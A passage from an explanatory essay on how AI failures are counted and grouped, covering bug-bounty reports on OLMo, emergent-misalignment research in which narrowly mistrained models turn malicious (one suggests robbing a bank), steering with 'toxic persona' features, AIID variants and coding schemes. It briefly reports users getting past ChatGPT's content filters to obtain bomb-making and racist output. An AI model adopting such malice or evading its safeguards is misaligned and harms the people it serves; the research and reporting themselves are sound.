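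Many of the reports also came from one setting. OLMo had a separate filter for harmful requests. When the filter found one, it should have replaced OLMo's answer with a fixed refusal. Instead, the organisers had set it to prompt OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo did not always follow. Participants couldn't see this, so they couldn't know that their reports shared a cause. Defenders of the repair rule can cite this case because someone could identify the setting and change it. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 reports that change would have resolved.

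Another participant at the event showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, which its documentation seemed to support, and that some of the advice was invented. The reviewers repaired this by changing only the documentation, to exclude legal advice, so a lawyer who ignored it would still have received false citations. Under the event's definition, the change nonetheless removed this flaw and every other legal-advice flaw, because the behaviour no longer contradicted the model's stated purpose.

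McGregor and colleagues suggested publishing accepted reports as they came in, which would save reviewers some work weeding out duplicates. Duplicates have since become a problem for ordinary software too. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants complained that AI tools were producing more duplicate reports and that outsiders often reported bugs companies had already found.

#### Flaws that several models share

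FLARE-AI, a reporting system that Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2026, deals more directly with flaws that transfer between models. Like a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others, it accepts every kind of flaw. The FLARE-AI researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found that organisations rarely pass reports on, and saw little evidence that developers share them with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw in four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms.

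FLARE-AI replaces these with one form that has six required fields. The software suggests recipients based on the systems listed in the report, and can send the report to developers, security agencies and incident databases in a format that other software can read.

This should help more developers hear about shared flaws, but it also creates duplicate reports. If the AIID, the OECD and three developers all receive the same report, anyone who adds up their totals will count it five times. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it can't compare a new report with earlier ones, and recipients have to find the duplicates themselves. The common format should make this easier, particularly if each copy carries the same identifier.

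Sending a report to four developers also doesn't establish that their models share a single flaw. Each developer can repair its own model without changing the others. The same is true of the FTP servers whose programmers all made the same mistake, and their flaws count as separate vulnerabilities.

### One internal feature behind many failures

Repairs would be a better guide if researchers could see what goes on inside a model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, came close to doing this for one set of failures. Earlier researchers had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to code, a result known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, got the same result by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and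 several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

They looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many *features*, each of which tends to be active for a certain kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They then *steered* the model with each one, strengthening or weakening the feature while the model ran.

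Ten features had the strongest effect. The most important, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

This is the best evidence so far that quite different failures can share a mechanism. Sorting by type would put the bank robbery and a piece of insecure code in different categories. The evidence also shows that a mechanism can be present before anyone sees a failure. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona was already more active, but the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment.

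The evidence doesn't show that all these failures are the same, though. Strengthening the toxic persona led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm could produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature matched any model's behaviour. There were also at least nine sets of bad data, so a developer deciding which data to remove has several faults to find, even if they all act through the same feature.

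#### Why a common remedy need not mean a common cause

Wang and colleagues also repaired a model they had trained on insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

Under the repair rule, the wide range of malicious behaviour that health advice repaired would count as one failure. But after further training, the model that had received health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one that had received secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour without fully undoing the training that caused it. The insecure code and the malice came from the same bad data, but the health advice worked much better on the malice. Failures with a common cause may therefore need different remedies.

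A single remedy can also work on failures with different causes, if it acts after those causes have led to the same kind of error. For example, looking up every citation catches false ones regardless of what produced them.

Later work on open models makes it even harder to identify a failure from its remedy. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four models from three families on bad medical, legal or security advice. They tested 126 promising features and found 25 that could make a well-behaved model misaligned. With one of these features, the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after bad training.

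A repair doesn't reveal a failure's cause when an unrelated change also repairs it. In two of the four models, weakening the feature that was best at causing misalignment failed to repair the model across all three subjects. Strengthening a completely different feature often worked. In a model called Gemma 2, misaligned answers after bad medical training fell from 27.5% to 1.25% when the researchers strengthened a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty, and to close to 1% when they weakened a feature for megalomaniac declarations.

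Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any bad training, which supports the idea that the training strengthens a character the model already had. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the model becomes worse at keeping its characters distinct and stable, and outlines an experiment to tell the two explanations apart. Under either explanation, many failures would come from one change in the model, but the repair might differ.

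In these experiments, the researchers deliberately caused the misalignment with narrow training. Everyday failures such as false citations may not share a feature, and there may be no bad data to find.

### Different models with the same wrong answers

Similar failures also appear in models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

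| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The agreement was higher for models from the same company and, on Hugging Face, for models with the same base architecture. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between more accurate models, even after accounting for these connections. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

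These figures show that the errors are similar, but not that they have the same cause. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are so tempting that two students who have never met will often pick the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models agree on a "wrong" answer, which might explain part of the link with accuracy. Shared training data is another plausible cause, but the leaderboard results aren't enough to distinguish it from these.

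*Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examines 86,726 errors that stopped code written by seven language models from compiling or running. The error patterns differed substantially between models and between programming languages. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because a program can fail in far more ways than a multiple-choice answer, and the study left out programs that ran but gave the wrong result. It suggests that how alike two models' failures look depends a good deal on the task.

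Some failures can also go uncounted because models share errors. Developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grading model tends to overrate less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Mistakes that many models share are therefore the most likely to go uncounted.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to choose job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every rejection was a mistake. But suppose a good candidate fails to find a job because 20 different models wrongly reject them for the same reason.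 Under the repair rule, these are 20 flaws, because correcting one model gets the candidate only one interview. An investigator looking for the reason would count one mechanism.

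## Variants: separate events with the same system, cause and harm

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) decide whether two failures are the same by comparing the systems, causes and harms. If all three match closely enough, the editors can file the later event as a *variant* of the earlier one rather than give it its own full record. They can't base the decision on repair because they seldom know how a developer could repair a model.

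### Too many incidents to write up

McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed variants in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* in November 2022, when the AIID had a little over 300 incidents. Their example was facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. If someone reported every Palestinian the software misidentified, each report would describe a separate harm, and an editor would have to write up each one by hand. Each new record would also mean more work for the people who investigate and classify incidents. McGregor et al. expected the same problem with generative models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which could produce thousands of unreported incidents.

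OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days after the date on the paper. In a blog post that December, McGregor, Paeth and Lam wrote that the number of incidents had more than doubled that year and that they expected the curve to become vertical soon. They also thought a large collection of variants, with the inputs that had led to harm, would show developers where their systems perform badly and could become the basis for safety tests. Anyone can therefore submit a variant with the prompt and the answer, even if no newspaper has covered it.

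The definition has changed since then. Atherton and McGregor give the current version in their guide of October 2026.

| Condition | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | The same | The same |
| Causes | The same | "Substantially similar" |
| Harms | "Similar" | "Substantially similar" |

The 2026 version also calls a variant a "distinct" incident, which makes clear that a second article about the same event is not a variant. The condition on harms is now slightly stricter. The condition on causes is looser, which is sensible because news reports rarely contain enough detail to show that two failures had the same cause.

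In 2026, the AIID's public pages used a third wording, describing a variant as having "the same causes, harms, and AI system". A member of the public who follows that wording might decide not to submit an event that an editor would accept.

### When is it the same system?

A product can keep its name while its developer replaces all the technology behind it. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically identical to one with the same name in 2026, but they don't tell editors when an update creates a new system. Suppose the developer of the Chicago lawyer's chatbot installs a new model every three months. If each new model counts as a new system, the Houston filing can be a variant only if no update came between the two filings. If editors go by the name instead, a false citation from 2022 and one from 2026 can be variants even though nothing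 of the original model remains. Editors could count only large updates, but enough small ones can also replace the whole model.

Suppose a legal publisher sells a research assistant that runs on the same model as the chatbot, and both invent cases. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly, to include the interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows around a model. The assistant and the chatbot are therefore probably two systems, and an editor would link their failures as related incidents. By contrast, when two products contain the same faulty library, the CVE list gives the flaw one identifier.

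Taken literally, the broad definition of a system would rule out almost every variant. If operators and workflows are part of the system, the Chicago and Houston law offices belong to different systems even if both lawyers used the same chatbot on the same day. Editors presumably have to ignore the office and consider only the product, at least when they compare two events.

Editors often don't know which product was involved. Atherton and McGregor say that if the system is unknown in either event, linking the two as related incidents is usually safer than calling one a variant of the other. They also tell editors not to guess the developer when a lawyer hasn't disclosed which tool produced a citation. According to an older page of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses the AIID's records, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. If the system is unknown about as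 often, and independently in each incident, editors know both systems in only about a quarter of pairs.

The rule is cautious, but it makes the number of incidents depend on what people admit. An editor may record the two filings as one incident and one variant if both lawyers name the chatbot, but will record them as two incidents if the Houston lawyer refuses to say.

### Similar causes and similar harms

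How similar two causes seem depends on how much detail the editor has. Paeth and colleagues mention two AIID incidents involving Tesla cars. In one, a car that was allegedly driving itself braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pileup. In the other, Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow stop light. An engineer would probably look for two different faults. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses a similar pair, unexpected braking and a misread stop sign, to show how a classification can hide such a difference. Without enough context, someone might attribute both to *distribution shift*, meaning that the system met conditions unlike those it was trained on.

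News reports seldom provide that context, so in practice "substantially similar" causes may mean causes that look alike in the newspapers.

Failures with exactly the same cause may not be variants if their harms differ. Suppose a chatbot gives two people the same wrong dose for a painkiller. One notices the mistake and doesn't take the dose, while the other takes it and spends a week in hospital. These are not variants, because the harms are so different. The first may not even be an incident, since Atherton and McGregor usually treat a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error. Similarly, the two misunderstood approaches to Dulles in 1974 would not be variants, because one crew landed safely.

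Even when an event meets all three conditions, an editor may open a new incident if calling it a variant would hide distinct actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. Atherton and McGregor provide a template for explaining this decision in the editor's notes. The exception could easily cover most repeats. The Chicago and Houston filings involve different lawyers, cities and judges, so an editor could justify a separate record for Houston whichever chatbot the lawyer used. Two editors could therefore follow the guide correctly and count different numbers of incidents.

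### A chain of similar filings

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Being the same event is transitive. If the Tribune's article and the judge's order describe the same filing, and the order and a blog post describe the same filing, then so do the article and the blog post. Similarity is not transitive, because small differences can add up until A no longer resembles C, even though both resemble B.

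Suppose four lawyers file invented citations from the same version of the same chatbot. The causes are alike, but the amount the other side wastes on looking for the cases varies:

- Chicago: $500
- Houston: $2,000
- Denver: $8,000
- Miami: $32,000

The editor considers two harms substantially similar if one is no more than five times the other. The cost rises by a factor of four from each filing to the next, so consecutive filings are similar. But Denver cost 16 times as much as Chicago, and Miami 64 times as much, so neither is similar to Chicago.

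An editor can add a filing to a group if it is similar to *any* member, which statisticians call single linkage. Alternatively, the editor can compare each filing only with the incident at the centre of the group, normally the first one reported.

| Method | Groups | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | Chicago / Houston / Denver / Miami | 4 |
| By links | Chicago, Houston, Denver, Miami | 1 |
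| Around a central case, Chicago reported first | Chicago, Houston / Denver, Miami | 2 |
| Around a central case, Houston reported first | Houston, Chicago, Denver / Miami | 2 |

Grouping by links treats a $500 nuisance and a $32,000 loss as repeats of each other. Grouping around a central case avoids this, but the groups depend on which filing is reported first. If there were a fifth filing, in Seattle, that cost $128,000, the number of incidents could also depend on the order. If the reports arrive in order of cost, the editor creates three incidents: Chicago, Denver and Seattle. If Houston comes first and the others follow in order of cost, the editor creates two, Houston and Miami.

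The AIID seems to group variants around a central case. According to its pages, editors put variants under the first reported incident, and the identifier that McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed has one number for the incident and one for the variant, with no place for a variant of a variant. But both definitions only require a match with "a known" incident, and a variant is itself an incident. If Houston was already a variant of Chicago, an editor who compared Denver with Houston could start a chain of variants without breaking the definition. The 2026 wording makes such chains more likely, because causes as well as harms can now change gradually from one event to the next.

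Among variants, A may match B and B may match C even though A doesn't match C. All three verdicts may be right, so the editor still has to decide where to divide the group. If the same pattern appears when researchers group reports of a single event, at least one verdict must be wrong, and a researcher can go back to find it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, grouped reports in this second way. It first used software to cluster records that were dated within 45 days of each other and had similar titles and summaries. A language model then split each cluster into incidents. Two further runs checked every pair that the model had judged to be the same, and the study went with the majority of the three verdicts.

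### The variants people have recorded

Variants were meant for failures like invented citations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 464* covers ChatGPT making up references, and is dated 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released. In August 2026 it had one approved variant, which was evidently a software test. The variant was dated 1 January 2000, and its description consisted of "New text example with more than 80 characters" followed by lorem ipsum placeholder text.

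The real repeats have their own records in the AI Incident Database. *Mata v. Avianca* is Incident 541. Incident 709 concerns a person without a lawyer in Manchester, England, who gave a court one invented case and invented passages from three real ones, all from ChatGPT. The judge found the mistake inadvertent and imposed no penalty. Both cases involved ChatGPT and had similar causes. The Manchester case is about as good a candidate for a variant as an editor is likely to find, because it has only one report and a mild outcome. An editor could still argue that the harms differed, since Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata*.

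More serious repeats also get separate records. The AI Incident Database has one incident for the suicide of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon and another for the suicide of a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Both families have sued, alleging that ChatGPT failed to intervene. Separate records seem right here because the people, countries and lawsuits are different.

Editors have sometimes filed less serious repeats as reports under a single incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 420*, about users who got past ChatGPT's content filters, has 11 reports, which include different people's demonstrations of racist output, bomb-making instructions and sexual content. Some of these could have been variants, and others differ so much in harm that they might have needed their own incidents. The Japanese version of the page still listed 11 reports and no variants in September 2026.

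So serious repeats seem to have become incidents and minor ones reports, leaving few to be recorded as variants. These are only a few records out of more than a thousand, though, and other incidents may have genuine variants. The AIID doesn't publish a total number of variants. Its *Apps and Summaries* page lists charts of the growth in incidents and reports but none for variants, although a researcher could download the database and count them.

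Published totals leave out variants too. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes variants, then gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a US government workshop in May, used the number of reports as the headline figure. Editors don't list a variant as a separate incident, so it doesn't raise the incident total, and it needn't add a report either. Recording 2,000 false court filings as separate incidents would more than double the total of 1,460 given in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), while recording them as variants would leave it unchanged.

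The number of incidents in the AIID hasn't risen as steeply as McGregor, Paeth and Lam expected in 2022. The database had slightly over 400 incidents that December and 1,460 by April 2026, an increase of about 26 a month. Chatbots may still fail as often as they expected, because most failures never reach a newspaper and few users seem to have submitted them as variants. The shortage of reports may have been a bigger problem than the shortage of editors that variants were meant to relieve.

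### Should editors collapse repeats?

Collapsing repeats into one incident saves editors time. An editor who creates an incident has to write a title and description, find a date, and identify the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system. If each incident takes half an hour, 2,000 false filings would take 1,000 hours. Language models can now draft much of this, which weakens the argument considerably. But Atherton and McGregor require editors to open the source and check every important field in AI-assisted work, so much of the work remains. In the May talk, McGregor said of deliberate misuse that "we are approaching an infinity", so the number of incidents may also keep growing.

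Collapsing also makes the database easier to read. Without it, someone who wants to know how chatbots can go wrong would have to scroll through 2,000 invented citations to find the other failures. This is a good reason to hide repeats on the page, but not to leave them out of the data. The website could show one entry with a button that opens the rest. Charlotin's database shows that a long list of repeats can be useful to people with a particular interest in them.

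The main objection to collapsing variants is that it hides how often a failure happens, which matters for any base rate. One reply is that each variant is still a record, so researchers can count variants if each has a date and a number. The count is lost only if nobody submits the variants or publishes the total, and both seem to have happened at the AIID. Another reply is that the AIID was never a reliable guide to frequency, because its contents depend on what journalists cover and what editors have time for. That is true, but a database that already misses most failures has more reason to keep the ones it finds. Under the grouping instructions in *Whose Risks Count?*, separate occurrences of the same kind stay separate, so repeats add to the paper's total.

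Recording an event as a variant can also obscure who was harmed. The variant under Incident 464 has fields for the date, the circumstances, and the inputs and outputs, but it shows no separate list of the people harmed. If an editor recorded the Houston filing in this form, someone searching for harmed litigants might not find it. The editor could mention the opposing side in the description, and many victims would rather not have their names in a public database. Atherton and McGregor already prefer to identify people by group, such as "elderly scam victims", unless the name matters, but a group label helps only if the record has a place for it.

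A short record for each repeat, with its date, place, system and the group harmed, would meet most of these objections with less work than a full incident. The identifier that McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed in 2022 could already number these records. A false filing in Houston might be AIID:541.1, and the next one AIID:541.2. Researchers could count all the filings, while other readers would see a single entry for *Mata*. Editors would still have to decide which filings belong under 541, and their decision would still depend partly on which one they had recorded first.

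## Recognising a mechanism that recurs

Filing repeats under *Mata* would link only events in which one chatbot did similar harm in similar ways, so it would not link an invented court case to a wrong drug dose from another company's chatbot, even if the same mechanism produced both. To find such recurrences, a database needs labels that very different events can share. Someone reads each record and chooses labels from a list, which researchers call *coding* the record. A search for one label then finds every event that has it.

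### Labels for harms and labels for causes

The main schemes differ in what their labels describe.

| Scheme | Used for | Labels mainly describe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | Software and hardware flaws | Causes | Missing authentication |
| Aviation occurrence categories | Accidents and incidents | What happened, with some causes | Loss of control in flight |
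| CSET harm taxonomy | AI incidents | Harms and their setting | Harm to civil liberties |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) | AI incidents | Technical causes | Distributional bias |

MITRE maintains the CWE alongside the CVE list. It has more than 900 entries, arranged in four levels called pillar, class, base and variant (no relation to the AIID's variants). One branch looks like this, in plain words:

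| Level | Type of flaw |
|---|---|
| Pillar | Poor control over a resource, such as memory or a file |
| Class | Reading or writing outside a block of memory |
| Base | Writing outside a block of memory |
| Variant | Writing outside a block of memory on the call stack |

MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* distinguishes a weakness, such as "missing authentication", from its technical impact, such as "gain privileges". Two flaws that let an attacker gain privileges may need different repairs, so a shared impact is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

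Some failures need more than one weakness. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a *chain* as a sequence in which one weakness leads to another, as when an integer overflow causes a buffer overflow. In a *composite*, several weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. The Chicago filing resembles a composite because it required both a chatbot that invents cases and a lawyer who didn't look them up. Either weakness can recur without the other, as when a lawyer copies a false citation from a research service.

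Aviation investigators code what happened separately from why it happened. ICAO's *ADREP Taxonomy*, the scheme for coding accident reports, has one list of occurrence categories and others for events, descriptive factors and explanatory factors. Both of the 1974 approaches to Dulles would now be categorised as controlled flight into terrain, which includes near collisions, so an investigator looking into the fatal approach could find the harmless one. But the category also includes flights whose crews misread an altimeter or lost their way in cloud. Only the explanatory factors would show that both Dulles crews had misunderstood the same clearance.

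An accident can have several categories. If pilots turn sharply to avoid a mountain and then lose control, ICAO wants coders to record both the abrupt manoeuvre and the loss of control. In other cases, coders record only the cause. When a component failure cuts an unmanned aircraft's data link and the aircraft strays off course, CICTT, the joint industry and ICAO team that writes the definitions, tells coders to record only the component failure. A search for loss of control would miss that event. More elaborate coding would not necessarily help. *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*, from Australia's transport safety investigator, the ATSB, reports that a relatively simple scheme greatly improved the quality of the agency's data.

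The two AIID taxonomies divide the work differently. CSET, the scheme from Georgetown, mainly describes harm. An early edition, AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, had one field for causes, with three broad choices:

- *Specification* (45 incidents): the system's behaviour didn't match what its designer or operator really wanted.
- *Robustness* (35): the system couldn't cope safely with its surroundings or inputs.
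- *Assurance* (16): nobody could adequately monitor or control the system.

The cause of another 22 incidents was unknown. The later edition, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, has detailed fields for the harm, the people affected and the setting, but no such list of causes. According to its instructions, annotators probably won't have enough information to name the AI methods involved.

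GMF tries to classify the causes of failures. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how an annotator does this. The annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which the news reports usually make clear. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and uses them, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the system was built and what probably went wrong.

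Annotators gave the first 41 incidents an average of 3.8 technical causes each and marked 49% of their labels as known rather than potential. That percentage seems to include labels for goals and methods as well as causes. If every goal was known, about 39% of the other labels were known.

This procedure makes good use of scarce information, but it weakens the labels as evidence of recurrence. An annotator might attribute one translation failure to *distributional bias*, meaning that the training data represented some groups or situations badly, and then use that record to infer the cause of the next translation failure. The two incidents would then share a cause in the database partly because the annotator assumed they did. Causes marked "known" are therefore much stronger evidence that a mechanism recurs.

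### One arrest at three levels

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate their method on a 2017 incident in which Facebook mistranslated a Palestinian man's post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic under a photo of himself beside a bulldozer. Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him because of the translation and released him some hours later.

An annotator could code this incident at three levels, each of which makes different events count as a recurrence.

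| Level | Code | A recurrence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Wrongful arrest | Detroit police arresting Robert Williams in 2020 after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a shoplifter |
| Task | Mistranslation | Facebook's offensive translation of a post about the Thai king's birthday in 2020 |
| Technical cause | Too little colloquial Arabic in the training data (potential) | A speech program mishearing an accent that was rare in its training data |

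All three codes are reasonable. A civil liberties lawyer would want the first, the team that runs the translation software the second, and a researcher who assembles training data the third. The incident also has a human cause, because no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The same kind of human failure recurs in Chicago and Houston, where the lawyers also relied on a machine's output they could have had checked.

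The choice of level can change a published ranking. MITRE ranks the most dangerous weaknesses each year by how many vulnerabilities they cause and how severe those are. Until 2025, it first converted the labels to a simplified list of 130 weaknesses, which replaced many precise labels with broader ones. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that improper privilege management dropped out of the top 25 when this conversion stopped. It had 219 vulnerabilities under its own label, but would have had 633 if all the narrower weaknesses below it had been included. MITRE thinks the old method would probably have kept it in the top 25.

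Labelling the same flaw at two levels of detail can also inflate a count. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes a numbering authority that often gave a vulnerability both a precise label and a broader label that includes it. The ranking counts every label, so MITRE deleted the broader label wherever the authority had supplied both.

### How well coders agree

A label can reveal a recurrence only if different people would apply it to the same events. Two coders will agree on some records by luck, so researchers usually report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for this:

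κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of records and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

Engineers who can see a company's internal records agree well about the causes of failures. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a rulebook to sort 156 failures of AI services into four root causes. When 31 of the failures were coded again, the kappa was 0.89. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93 for root causes and 0.92 for symptoms, although these are the best results after several rounds of labelling. Causes therefore aren't necessarily harder to code than symptoms.

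Public databases contain far less information about what caused a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a model that became biased because of the instructions its developer gave the people rating its answers. A news report would rarely mention those instructions.

#### Language models as coders

Language models can code thousands of records cheaply, and two recent papers compare them with people. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) used a model to identify which work tasks involved AI in a sample of 100 incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tested, on two subjects, whether a model could pick out incidents that met a precise definition.

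| Task | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Work tasks involving AI | 0.89 | 0.76, then 0.97 with a better prompt |
| Injuries from automated vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| AI chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The 0.97 is probably too high, because the researchers refined the prompt and then tested it on the same 100 incidents. In the other paper, the model seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another, but this result is based on three or four human raters and one run of a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model did worse than people at deciding whether the defined kind of harm had occurred in the vehicle cases (0.51 against 0.80). Stronger models now exist and would probably do better.

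Language models might struggle with categories that overlap. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of risk, then checked samples by hand. They found that 93% of the labels for prompt injection were right, but only 13% of those for attacks on the stored embeddings that some AI products search, largely because the models confused these attacks with poisoned training data.

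Some of the disagreement came from the categories. A deepfake video of a politician could be misinformation, deliberate misuse of AI or a way round a safety filter, and Lambros and Wilson concluded that neither people nor models could reliably separate the three. The count for each type therefore depends on which label a coder prefers.

#### Agreeing on the wrong label

Coders can also agree on every incident and still classify them in a way that hides a recurring mechanism. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI incidents into classes and agreed on all of them. Some of the incidents involved invented legal advice or citations. Both coders noticed that the mechanism was hallucination but classified these incidents by their consequence, legal liability, so a search for hallucinations would miss them. Twenty agreements are weak evidence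 of near-perfect reliability, because coders who disagree on 10% of records would still have about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20.

The same confusion affects the CWE labels in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's expanded version of the CVE list. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares each label with the code, the repair and the security notice. In one vulnerability, software sometimes reused a number that its encryption method requires to be different every time. The NVD labelled this as exposure of sensitive information, which was the result of the mistake, so a researcher using the labels to count cases of reused numbers would miss it.

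Across 15,556 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 49.7% of the labels matched the program's choice and another 31.4% were defensible alternatives. The program itself chose the right label in 85 of 100 test cases. It flagged 564 labels as contradicting the evidence, and people confirmed 434 of these as errors, or 2.8% of all the labels. About four fifths of the errors put the vulnerability in the wrong family of weaknesses, so even a broad search of the correct family would miss them.

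### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before. Its nose kept pitching down until the crew switched off the motor that adjusts the tail, and they landed safely in Jakarta. They described some of the symptoms in the maintenance log but did not mention that they had switched off the motor.

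The cause of the dives soon became clear. Software called MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a sensor showed the plane meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and the one it was using read about 21 degrees too high. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an emergency directive that a single false reading could make the plane dive repeatedly. The directive told pilots how to switch off the motor but did not mention MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manuals.

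In an analysis dated 3 December 2018, the FAA projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. It assumed the fleet would reach about 4,800 planes and 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the analysis a year later.

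The FAA could make this projection from a single crash because it knew the mechanism. A list of accidents would have had only one entry, so it could not have shown a pattern. But the projection was probably much too low. If each plane flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 plane-years of service. Roughly 350 planes were flying that winter, which adds up to about 93 plane-years between the analysis and the second crash on 10 March 2019. At the projected rate, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1%.

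On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day, and most other countries soon followed. On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for doing so, but it grounded the plane a day later because of two new pieces of evidence. Satellite tracking showed that the plane had climbed and dived much as the Lion Air plane had, and a part from the wreckage showed that the tail had been set to push the nose down. The flight recorders later confirmed that MCAS had acted on a false reading.

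The two crashes were the same in some respects and different in others.

| | Lion Air | Ethiopian Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| Why the sensor was wrong | A repair shop had calibrated it badly | Disputed: Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, and the US NTSB a probable bird strike |
| What the software did | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Pushed the nose down repeatedly |
| What the crew did | Pulled the nose back up but left the motor on | Switched the motor off, then on again when they couldn't move the tail by hand |

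The two crashes match in the software, where one repair could have prevented both. The sensors had separate faults, one for a repair shop to correct and one that might involve a bird, and someone who looked only at the crews might see two different training problems. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once per warning. These changes protect the plane from a false reading whatever caused it, which is the best reason for calling the crashes one failure.

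### How Tesla's crashes became one alleged defect

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes shared a piece of software that engineers could examine. It was much harder to establish the link between crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road.

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died too. The NTSB examined both crashes and each time blamed the driver's inattention partly on a design that allowed it. In 2017 the NTSB had asked six carmakers, including Tesla, to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention.

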